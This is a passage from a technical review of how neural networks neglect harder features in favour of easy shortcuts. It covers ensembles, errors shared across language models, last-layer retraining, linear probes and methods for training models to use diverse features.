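Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit that the background had indicated in training. With squared error and eight backgrounds per digit, this follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to more than 100%, so some reassigned backgrounds must still have matched the correct digit, and even a model that ignored the background would have a follow rate above zero. The rate describes only the averaged prediction, so we can't tell from it whether each network relied less on backgrounds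 or whether their mistakes cancelled out.

At 16 backgrounds per digit, a larger single network again did better than a small ensemble, scoring 25.4 points more than two averaged networks with nearly the same total number of weights. But at eight backgrounds per digit, the two larger architectures scored only 13.0% and 26.6% as single networks, compared with 71.3% for the small one, perhaps because they could memorise more backgrounds. Hidayat excluded runs of the larger networks that failed to fit the ordinary data, which makes this comparison less certain.

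### Why weaker subgroups can gain without new features

Averaging can help a disadvantaged subgroup even if every network uses the same features. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) averaged up to 20 ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on CelebA photographs or CheXpert chest X-rays. They varied the proportions of men and women in the training data. When 80% of the CelebA training photographs showed men, averaging raised accuracy on hair colour by 1.5 points for men, whose hair colour was harder to classify, and by 0.7 points for women.

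On the X-rays, with 40% men, accuracy started lower for women than for men, and an ensemble of 20 networks improved it by 4.4%. The gap was smallest with three networks, and larger ensembles were more accurate for women than for men.

These gains are not evidence that averaging overcomes a shortcut, because Claucich and colleagues balanced hair colour within each sex on CelebA to remove known spurious correlations. A more likely explanation is that predictions vary more between runs for the harder group, which leaves more variance for averaging to remove. In support of this, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), cited by Claucich and colleagues, found that groups benefit unequally from ensembles when the members' predictions vary more for one group than for another.

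### Errors shared by language models

Language models from different companies have more reasons to differ than the members of a deep ensemble, yet they also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so agreement on correct answers could not inflate the result.

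| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

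Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their own measure. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on questions that were harder for the models, so difficulty explained little of the trend. Both studies use models released by early 2025, so neither measures the overlap among current systems.

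A baseline of random wrong answers also underestimates how often models would agree without sharing a shortcut. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and competent models may choose the most plausible one. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase agreement on answers marked wrong, because accurate models would give the same correct answer. Both effects could grow as models improve and make fewer careless errors.

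The overlap matters in practice, whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to more firms helped much less than it would have with independent rankings.

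### Shared bias or shared data?

Simplicity bias would lead models to rely on the same easy feature in any dataset that contains it. Training on the same data would also expose them to the same gaps, labelling errors and misleading correlations, even if they had no preference for easy features. Members of a deep ensemble have the same data, architecture and training method, so overlap in their predictions alone can't distinguish the two causes.

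All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' networks gave the wrong label to the same 526 of the 9,815 examples in the ordinary test set. These examples account for about a third of a typical network's errors, and no vote among the networks could correct them. Simplicity bias probably explains only some of these failures. Some examples were arguably mislabeled in the dataset itself, and others required counting or knowledge of the world, so simplicity bias isn't needed to explain them. In still other examples, the two sentences shared many words but the first did not imply the second, which is where the word-overlap shortcut would predict errors.

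Hidayat's experiment better isolates the effect of an easy feature. The background always predicted the label, and the networks always trained on the same data as one another, but they stopped relying on the background as it became harder to learn. Shared data alone would not explain that change.

Researchers have not yet separated the causes of shared errors in language models. Kim and colleagues' regression includes company, architecture and accuracy, but not the overlap in training data. Models with the same architecture may also share data or starting weights. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching from a transformer to Mamba, a different architecture, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The reason could be shared training text or a bias common to both architectures. Separating these explanations would require training the same architecture on separately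 collected texts that contain the same easy feature. If the models still made the same mistakes, shared documents could not be the explanation.

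## Are the neglected features missing from the network or only unused?

On the standard benchmarks, neglected features are mostly unused rather than missing. A network that misclassifies waterbirds over land usually computes enough about the bird to classify it correctly, and a new output layer can use that information. This is less true when a network starts from random weights and the simple feature always predicts the label correctly in training. Its hidden layers may then reveal no more about the harder feature than those of a network never exposed to it.

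### Three kinds of neglect

The output layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them might never compute the animal's shape. It might compute the shape but give it no weight in the output layer. Or it might give the shape so little weight that the background determines the label whenever the two features favor different labels.

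Three tests help distinguish these cases. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a feature, such as the animal's shape, from the frozen values in a hidden layer. Last-layer retraining also freezes the hidden layers but fits a new output layer for the original task, using examples in which the background no longer predicts the label. Shuffling the feature shows how much the original network depends on it.

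| What the network does with shape | Probe for shape | New output layer | Shape shuffled in the original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never computes it | Fails | Fails | Nothing changes |
| Computes it but gives it no weight | Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing changes |
| Computes it but gives it too little weight | Succeeds | Succeeds | Logits change, labels rarely do |

The pixels always contain the animal's shape, and a powerful enough decoder could extract it from them. A more useful test of whether the network computes the shape is whether a linear classifier can read it from the hidden layers.

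### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known evidence that networks learn features they don't rely on comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the output layer, pass held-out images through the rest of the network, and rescale each hidden value to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
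3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background.
4. Fit a new output layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times and average the weights.

The method requires group labels for the held-out images but not for the training images. The researchers used each benchmark's validation set as the held-out images. The table gives test accuracy, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

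| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| With a new output layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

These worst-group accuracies are close to those of Group DRO, which scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Group DRO gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training image. The ERM baseline on CelebA is weak, however. Puli and colleagues raised its accuracy to 72.8% by tuning, so the new output layer improves on ERM there by less than the table suggests.

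The hidden layers must already have contained most of what the new output layer used, because the balanced Waterbirds images alone could not have taught the network about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

On the Waterbirds benchmark, even the original output layer used the bird, but a misleading background outweighed it. A network trained only on images where the background matched the type of bird scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that the logit for a whole image was roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

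Retraining the last layer on held-out data doesn't correct the bias unless those data are better balanced than the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both sets, with minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced. Earlier work had reported gains even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, but Hill and colleagues traced those gains to weak baselines and to methods that had balanced the groups indirectly.

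Their results still support the idea that the features are present. Fitting a new output layer on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that balance. Hidden layers trained on unbalanced data were therefore nearly as useful as those trained on balanced data, at least in the two pretrained models tested, ResNet-50 and BERT.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about shifts between sources of images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several sources, froze its hidden layers, and fitted a linear classifier that also had access to labelled images from the test source. This classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained with the same access, though it fell about 5 points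 short on a few sources. A real user would not have labelled images from the test source, so the comparison measures how well a classifier could do with these hidden layers rather than how well ordinary training does.

### What does pretraining contribute?

Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. A network fine-tuned on Waterbirds may therefore have already learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining.

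| How the hidden layers learned | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, features learned from ImageNet alone come within about four points of the full result, while features learned from Waterbirds alone do little better than guessing. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether ERM learns a harder feature in the presence of an easier one, because the network has mostly learned the harder feature during pretraining. The low score without pretraining also doesn't prove that the background kept the network from learning about birds, since Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, which may be too few to learn about birds from scratch whatever the background.

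CelebA better supports the optimistic view because the network learned most of what it needed from the benchmark itself, despite the spurious correlation with gender. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result also depended on fine-tuning, since a linear classifier with the same access to test images did not reliably do well on features from a network that was only pretrained.

Pretraining on a large dataset doesn't guarantee that a new output layer can recover a neglected feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classifies mostly by texture. On images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, its prediction matched the shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new output layer on versions of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on those altered images reached 81.4%. The new output layer closed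 about a fifth of the gap between the two networks, and closing the rest required different hidden layers.

### Would an untrained network pass the same test?

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen made images of large letters built from small copies of another letter. A linear decoder reading the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

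*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares probes on a trained molecule-generating network with probes on an untrained copy. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property tested. High probe scores therefore reflected the network's architecture and input format rather than anything it had learned.

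Random-feature theory explains why this happens. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a wide enough set of random nonlinear features lets a linear classifier recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input. The paper recommends also testing the reverse direction, by measuring how well the property predicts the hidden values. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because a network can store several features in overlapping directions that a linear probe can't separate.

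The fairest measure of what training has added is therefore the difference between a trained network and a suitable control. This difference can be negative, as it was for the losing feature in some layers of Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet.

### When the simple feature is never wrong

Kirichenko and colleagues also used two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the photographs in them entirely. The top half showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a digit from a harder pair, one of two kinds of clothing, or a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks from random weights rather than using pretrained ones, then fitted new output layers on balanced images.

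When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new output layer could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the top digit matched in every image, the original networks misclassified every image in their worst group, but the new output layer could still classify the harder digits and the clothing well.

The control undermines that result as evidence of a hidden, unused feature. The researchers trained other networks on the top digits alone, without the bottom half, and then gave them new output layers in the same way.

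| Bottom half | Network that never saw it | Network trained on both halves, perfect correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder digits | 92.5% | about 99% |
| Clothing | 92.1% | about the same |
| Photographs | 61.4% | about the same |

Training on both halves had added nothing measurable for clothing and photographs. The features that separate a 0 from a 1 also happen to separate a coat from a dress fairly well. The harder digits were the only case in which the network had clearly learned something about the bottom half that its output ignored.

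Gradient starvation would predict the difference between 99% and 100% agreement. Even one exception in a hundred images was enough for these networks to learn the harder feature.

A perfect correlation also creates a problem when retraining the output layer, because nothing in data without counterexamples favours the harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every minority example from the first stage of training on Waterbirds and CelebA, and still reached worst-group accuracies of 89.9% and 89.0% with a new output layer. But the hidden layers were pretrained, and the new layer was fitted on balanced data that included the missing groups, so the procedure still requires counterexamples.

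### Many copies of the simple feature

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose that when a network computes both features, its output layer favours the simple one because the hidden layers contain many copies of it. They trained a small convolutional network to tell coloured 1s from coloured 5s. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 had a correlation above 0.9 with colour, and only four with shape.

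Copying a feature has the same effect as enlarging it. Suppose the hidden layer contains d copies of one feature and a single copy of another that is equally predictive. In Addepalli and colleagues' simple model, the max-margin classifier gives each of the d + 1 values the same weight,

2 / (d + 1).

With nine copies, each weight is 0.2, so the copied feature has a total weight of 1.8 and the other has 0.2. This is the same nine-to-one ratio as in the example with inputs (3y, y), where one feature was three times as large.

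Hill and colleagues found that retrained output layers were still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because identical copies receive identical updates, so a layer that starts from zero favours the copied feature from the first step.

To counteract the copying, Addepalli and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

prediction loss + λ · ‖h − T(s)‖.

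Here h is the list of hidden values, s is the list of logits, and T is a second function trained at the same time to rebuild h from s. If the logits depend only on colour, T can't recover the shape and the penalty stays high. One version of the penalty counts only the worst-rebuilt value, so 26 copies of colour matter no more than one. In the simple model, this makes the total weight on all the copies equal to the weight on the single feature.

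They first retrain the output layer with this penalty, then freeze it and fine-tune the hidden layers. Freezing the output layer prevents a trivial solution in which the hidden layers keep only the simple feature and T rebuilds it perfectly.

Their main test used a ten-class version of the joined digits and photographs, where both parts always matched the label. A separate ResNet-18 processed each part, and the two networks connected only at the output layer. The researchers replaced the digit's hidden values with their average to measure what the photograph contributed.

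| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | 51.9% |
| ERM, new output layer on the same images | 52.7% |
| ERM, new output layer with the penalty | 59.1% |
| Penalty on the output layer, then on the hidden layers | 68.1% |
| ERM, new output layer on images with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained on images with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

The last two rows help separate information that was unused from information that was missing. ERM falls 36.6 points short of what the network could learn from the photographs. A new output layer that has to use the photographs recovers 13.2 of those points, so about a third of the shortfall was information in the hidden layers that the original output layer did not use. The other two-thirds was missing from the hidden layers, at least in a form a linear classifier could read. The exact split probably depends on the design,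 because giving the photograph its own ResNet may have protected it from some of the competition.

The penalty narrowed the gap without using any examples in which the digit was wrong. It also improved the hidden layers. After the full procedure, a new output layer trained with shuffled digits reached 77.4%, up from 65.1%. On five collections of more realistic images, average accuracy on unfamiliar sources rose from 63.3% to 66.8%. Most of that gain came from a few collections. Accuracy rose by eight points on camera-trap photographs and hardly at all on another set. The unit counts that support the copying hypothesis come from a single small network, so copying is a less certain explanation for the bias in large ones.

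Whitening corrects the same imbalance more directly. It rescales the hidden values so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes the advantage of a large or much-copied feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without whitening, an output layer with the usual penalty on squared weights favours the directions with the most variance. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, even though the output layer's training data kept the spurious correlation. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where Holstege and colleagues suggest that the misleading negation words may not be a high-variance feature. Their main tests, like those of Hill and colleagues, used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, so the results may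 not carry over to much larger pretrained models.

Like Muon, whitening would change nothing in the example with inputs (3y, y), where all the inputs lie along one direction. The reconstruction penalty wouldn't help there either, because the network can rebuild the weak feature exactly from the strong one. The methods can work on the joined images because photographs of the same class differ in ways that can't be predicted from the digits.

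## Can training on the same data be made to find other explanations?

Training on the same data can find other explanations, at least for images built from separate parts. Several methods train more than one model on the original training set and train them to differ, so that some use features that ordinary training neglects. The gains on natural photographs are much smaller. These methods can't identify which model is right, because all of them fit the training data.

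### Penalising models that respond in the same way

Teney and colleagues (2021) train a collection of classifiers at once and penalise any two that respond similarly to small changes in the input. They measure the response with the input gradient, which lists, for each input number, how much a classifier's output would change if that number rose slightly. If a classifier uses only the ground in a photo of an animal, the gradient's entries for the animal's pixels are zero.

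Training minimises

Σ (prediction loss of model i) + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of different models i and j and every training input hₖ. The symbol ∇gᵢ(hₖ) stands for the input gradient of model i's highest class score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product of two gradients multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when two models respond to the same input numbers in the same direction, and zero when they respond to entirely different ones. The models start from different random weights, because identical models would receive identical updates and never separate.

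In the cow example, the shape classifier has the logit 3a and the background classifier has the logit 3b. Their gradients with respect to (a, b) are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a dot product of 0. The gradients of two background classifiers have a dot product of 9. All these models fit the training photographs equally well, but the penalty is lower for the pair that contains both rules.

The penalty can leave predictions on the training points intact because it acts on slopes, not on values. Near a training input h₀, a model's output is approximately

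g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g(h₀).

The prediction loss pushes every model towards the correct value of the first term. The penalty makes the second term differ between models, so their predictions move apart as h moves away from h₀. Changing the ground from grass to sand lowers b by 2, which leaves the shape classifier's logit at +3 but lowers the background classifier's to 3 − 2 × 3 = −3. This calculation is exact because these classifiers are linear. In a real network, the approximation is reliable only close to the training photographs, and a photograph of a cow on a beach may be far from all of them.

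The penalty can also push models too far apart, since a dot product can be negative. Two models with logits 6a − 3b and −3a + 6b both output 3y on every training photograph, but their dot product is −36, far lower than for the pure shape and background classifiers. The first model labels the cow on the beach correctly, with a logit of +9, but grass lowers its logit for a cow. Teney and colleagues tried cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the gradients, and several more elaborate measures, but none worked better than the plain dot product.

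### Four features in one image

To test the method, Teney and colleagues extended the joined digits and photographs to collages of four blocks. Each collage contains an MNIST digit (0 or 1), a photographed house number (0 or 1), an item of clothing (a pullover or a coat) and a vehicle (a car or a truck). In the 51,200 training images, all four blocks match the label. Each of the four test sets randomises three of the blocks, so a model can exceed 50% accuracy only by using the fourth. The classifiers were small fully connected networks applied directly to the pixels.

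In each of five repetitions, 32 ordinary networks with different random seeds all used the MNIST digit and stayed at chance on the other blocks. Spectral decoupling and penalties on gradient size did not help, and the best dropout rate raised accuracy on the other blocks to only about 55%.

For each block, every collection of 32 networks trained with the gradient penalty contained some that used it. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in the collection for each block, averaged over five runs. The last row gives the accuracy of networks trained on images in which only that block was informative.

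| Training | MNIST digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Penalty, 32 networks | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Eight networks were enough to recover most of the information in the house number, but the clothing and vehicles needed more networks. Going from 32 networks to 96 added at most three points on any block. With 96 networks, the best ones closed 87% of the gap between chance and the last row for house numbers, 79% for clothing and 63% for vehicles.

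Choosing the best network on the test set inflates these scores slightly. The best of 32 networks that guessed at random would get about 51% on a test set of 10,240 images, so the choice can't explain 61%, let alone 82%. Most of the best networks also specialised in a single block. For example, the best one on house numbers was close to chance on digits and vehicles. The best one on vehicles was less specialised, as it also scored 56% on clothing.

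The collages suit this penalty unusually well because each feature has its own pixels, so two networks that use different features have gradients with a dot product near zero. In a photograph, by contrast, the same pixels can carry an animal's colour, texture and outline.

### Smaller gains on photographs

For natural images, Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden values of a frozen ResNet. They multiplied each gradient by these hidden values before comparing the classifiers, which worked better than using the gradient alone.

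The first test used Biased Activity Recognition, a set of photographs of six activities. The training images show each activity in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show it elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The table gives test accuracy for collections of 64 classifiers.

| Training | Average classifier | Ensemble | Best classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
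| Spectral decoupling | 64.3% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

The gradient penalty improved on ordinary training, but for the best classifier it did no better than spectral decoupling, which doesn't compare models. Differences between models therefore explain little of that gain. The researchers also used the shifted test images to choose the strength of every penalty, so all the penalised results are somewhat inflated.

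The second test was PACS, which contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The classifiers were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. On average over the four possible splits, the penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%, and a typical classifier's from 82.0% to 82.9%.

A best-of-64 score could reflect luck on one test set, so Teney and colleagues used the classifier that did best on the paintings to detect horses and people in a different collection of images. Its AUC was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary classifier and 76.3 for the best alternative penalty. This is better evidence that the method found something useful, though the test covers only two kinds of object.

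The same idea can work inside one network. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) applied a gradient penalty to the attention heads of a vision transformer. Attention heads are parallel components that each combine information from across the image. The penalty squares the cosine similarity between the heads' gradients, so it is lowest when the gradients are at right angles and doesn't reward the overshoot described above.

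The researchers trained on images that joined a digit and a vehicle, in which the digit matched the label 90% of the time. On test images where the digit was uninformative, the penalty raised accuracy from 56.9% to 62.3%, although ordinary training varied by about four points between runs. On Waterbirds, accuracy barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.9%. The gains were larger when the researchers kept only the best head, which they chose using labelled images from the shifted distribution. That head reached 70.1% on the joined images and 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 64.4% and 85.7% for the best head of an ordinary transformer.

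### Removing what the first network used

Another approach is to find out which parts of the input a trained network uses, delete them, and train a second network on what remains. This works best if the first network uses only a small part of the input. Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in some settings, a network with one hidden layer uses only one of its input numbers. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

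- Once the label is known, the input numbers vary independently of one another.
- The first number, x₁, is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones, with γ ≥ 1. A single cut at zero therefore separates the classes.
- No single cut on any other number separates them. Each of these numbers can be −1 or +1 in positive examples and 0 in negative ones, as in a 3-slab. At least one of them still separates the classes perfectly with more cuts.
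- The network has infinitely many ReLU units, and its starting weights allow the hidden features to change during training.
- Training uses the logistic loss and vanishingly small steps, and it converges.

Under these and some technical conditions, the trained network's output is proportional to

max(0, γx₁ + 1) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

This formula contains none of the other numbers, no matter how many of them predict the label. This theorem covers a broad family of datasets and the end point of training, whereas Shah and colleagues' theorem covered one dataset and only the early steps. However, it assumes that training converges and gives no estimate of how long that takes.

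The same pattern appeared less cleanly in real images. Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 hidden values of a pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, they identified three directions, each a weighted combination of those values. Shuffling the three directions across images lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, while shuffling everything else lowered it only to 91.5%. Shuffling everything else still changed the logits by about 25%, so the network fails the stricter test of invariance that Shah and colleagues used.

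Their method, OrthoP, has three steps:

1. Train a network and find the few directions that account for most of its first-layer weights.
2. Remove those directions from every input.
3. Train a second network on what is left, and average the two networks' logits.

In the theorem's setting, the second network provably depends only on the numbers that the first one did not use. On real data, it was often nearly as accurate as the first. On Waterbirds, the second network scored 89.9% and the first scored 90.3%. The gap was larger on the ten classes of Imagenette, where the second scored 71.9% and the first 79.7%.

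With OrthoP, the second network learned a rule only somewhat different from the first network's, and the two still made many of the same mistakes. When two networks were trained independently on Waterbirds, the worse one also made 97% of the better one's mistakes. OrthoP reduced this overlap to 85%. Within each class, it reduced the correlation between the two networks' logits from 0.997 to 0.938.

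In the noise test mentioned earlier, which altered the ResNet's hidden values, the OrthoP pair held up much better than a pair of independently trained networks. But the Waterbirds accuracies give each group the same weight it has in the training data, where the background nearly always matches the bird, so we can't tell from them whether the second network relied on the bird or on another aspect of the background.

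Deleting a direction can also remove too much. In the example with inputs (3y, y), removing the direction the first model learns turns every input into (0, 0), which destroys the weak feature along with the strong one. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem's setting because the input numbers there vary separately.

### Blocking directions in every layer

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by David Yunis, extends this idea to every layer and repeats it many times. The method rests on the observation that the leading singular directions of a trained weight matrix, those with the largest singular values, matter most for a network's predictions. It runs as follows:

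1. Train a network on the full dataset until it converges.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each weight matrix W, and store the leading input directions, usually three per matrix.
3. Restart with fresh weights and train again on the same data. At every step, remove the stored directions from both the gradient and the weights.
4. Add the new network's leading directions to the list and repeat.

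If the columns of V are the stored directions for a layer, the third step replaces the gradient G with

G · (I − V·Vᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The layer then can't respond to any part of its input that lies along a stored direction. The process must end when the stored directions fill the layer's whole input space.

Yunis criticises OrthoP for not using the singular directions, but Morwani and colleagues do use the leading singular directions of the first layer's weights. In that layer, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from the input. The methods differ in that Yunis also blocks directions in later layers and runs many more rounds.

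Yunis ran the test on the digits joined to cars and trucks, using a four-layer fully connected network. After each round, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class and measured how often the network gave the wrong label, then did the same with the vehicle. In the first rounds, swapping the digit caused errors on nearly every image, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. In late rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images, and swapping the digit caused errors on fewer than half. Pictures of the first layer's weights show that the first network detected whole digits, later ones detected finer and finer curves, and those in the last rounds also responded to the vehicle.

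Two comparisons suggest that blocking singular directions mattered. When Yunis instead treated all the weights as one long list of numbers and blocked directions in that larger space, the networks never learned to use the vehicles. Almost any two directions in a space that large are already nearly at right angles, so the restriction changes little. Repeated rounds with Muon did not produce networks that used the vehicles either.

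A linear probe gave weaker support. It distinguished cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy using the middle layers of five late networks, and with 65.1% using those of five early ones. The accuracy for the late networks had a spread of 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference between the two groups.

### Why blocking failed in larger networks

Yunis then trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, combined their hidden values, and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles scored 29.8% and ensembles trained with blocked directions scored 30.4%, which Yunis does not count as an improvement. Networks within each ensemble were also about as similar to each other internally with blocked directions as without them.

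Two weight vectors can be at right angles and still pick out nearly the same feature. Suppose one is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of 0.1, and the other is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of −0.1. Their dot product is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, but they compute nearly the same thing if the first input number varies much more than the others.

Training can also get around the restriction in hidden layers by reordering the units. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but the blocked directions no longer match the features they were meant to exclude. Yunis considers this a likely cause of the failure. Pixels can't be reordered this way, which may be why the method worked on the small network, whose first layer receives the whole image. A convolutional network's first layer receives only a small patch at a time, so blocking directions there can't remove an object-sized pattern.

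Yunis had more success penalizing networks for having similar representations. The penalty compares which images two networks represent similarly, so the order of their units doesn't matter. Ensembles trained with it reached 35.7% on CIFAR-100, about six points above ordinary ensembles. This shows that the ensemble's hidden layers held more information useful for a new task, but not whether any network had stopped relying on a shortcut.

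The improvement did not carry over to language models. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on a simplified version of Wikipedia. Ordinary ensembles had a loss of 7.68. Ensembles trained to penalise similar representations or similar predictions, or to give more weight to text that earlier models predicted poorly, had losses between 7.65 and 7.72, none clearly different from the ordinary ensembles. The representation penalty made the models' hidden values less similar, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed about as similar as before. Yunis concludes that training reduced the penalty without changing how the models predicted text.

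### Leaving the saddle in another direction

*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) uses the curvature of the loss to search for different solutions. The method starts at a saddle and follows the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. It branches repeatedly, so different runs can reach solutions that SGD would not find.

The two-layer version of the (3y, y) example, with w = u·v, shows why this could help. At the saddle where all the factors are zero, the loss curves downward most steeply when u₁ and v₁ grow together (eigenvalue −1.5), and less steeply when u₂ and v₂ grow together (eigenvalue −0.5). Gradient descent from small random weights soon follows the first direction and learns the strong feature. A search that also follows the second direction finds a model that uses only the weak feature, because u₁ and v₁ receive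 no gradient while both are exactly zero. But this second path is unstable, because if rounding errors give the strong feature even a tiny weight, that weight grows three times as fast as the weak feature's.

*Ridge Rider* starts from a saddle, and finding one can itself require an optimisation. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021) describes finding it by direct calculation in simple problems or by minimising the size of the gradient. It also notes that computing all the eigenvectors of the Hessian often requires too much computation to be practical. Repeated multiplication by the Hessian can find a few of them with much less computation and without storing the full matrix. With redundant features, however, the useful direction may not be among those few.

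### What the search costs and how it goes wrong

The gradient penalty is cheap when the classifiers are small. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop. A collection of 96 models has 4,560 pairs, but the program doesn't need to compare each pair separately, because

Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ (over i ≠ j) = |Σ ∇gᵢ|² − Σ |∇gᵢ|².

The computation required rises in proportion to the number of models. The main addition to ordinary training is calculating the second derivatives needed to adjust the gradients.

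On photographs, the method needs little compute because all the classifiers share one frozen ResNet, but this limits them to features that the ResNet already computes. The collage classifiers worked directly on pixels, so Yunis's claim that the method fails without a pretrained model is too strong. Those networks were tiny, however, and Teney and colleagues had not tried the penalty on full-sized ones. OrthoP needs only one extra network, while Yunis's method needs a complete training run for every round. In the small experiment, each run took 2,000 passes through the data.

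A method can also split one feature among several models. A digit covers many pixels, so two models can use different parts of the same digit and still have gradients at right angles. Teney and colleagues had this problem when they first trained their models one after another. Each new model used another pixel of the MNIST digit, and none used a different block, even after they had trained a very large number of models. Training them all in parallel worked much better. Yunis's networks also used finer and finer details of the digit before they used the vehicle, which suggests that successive training succeeds only after it has removed nearly all of the easy feature.

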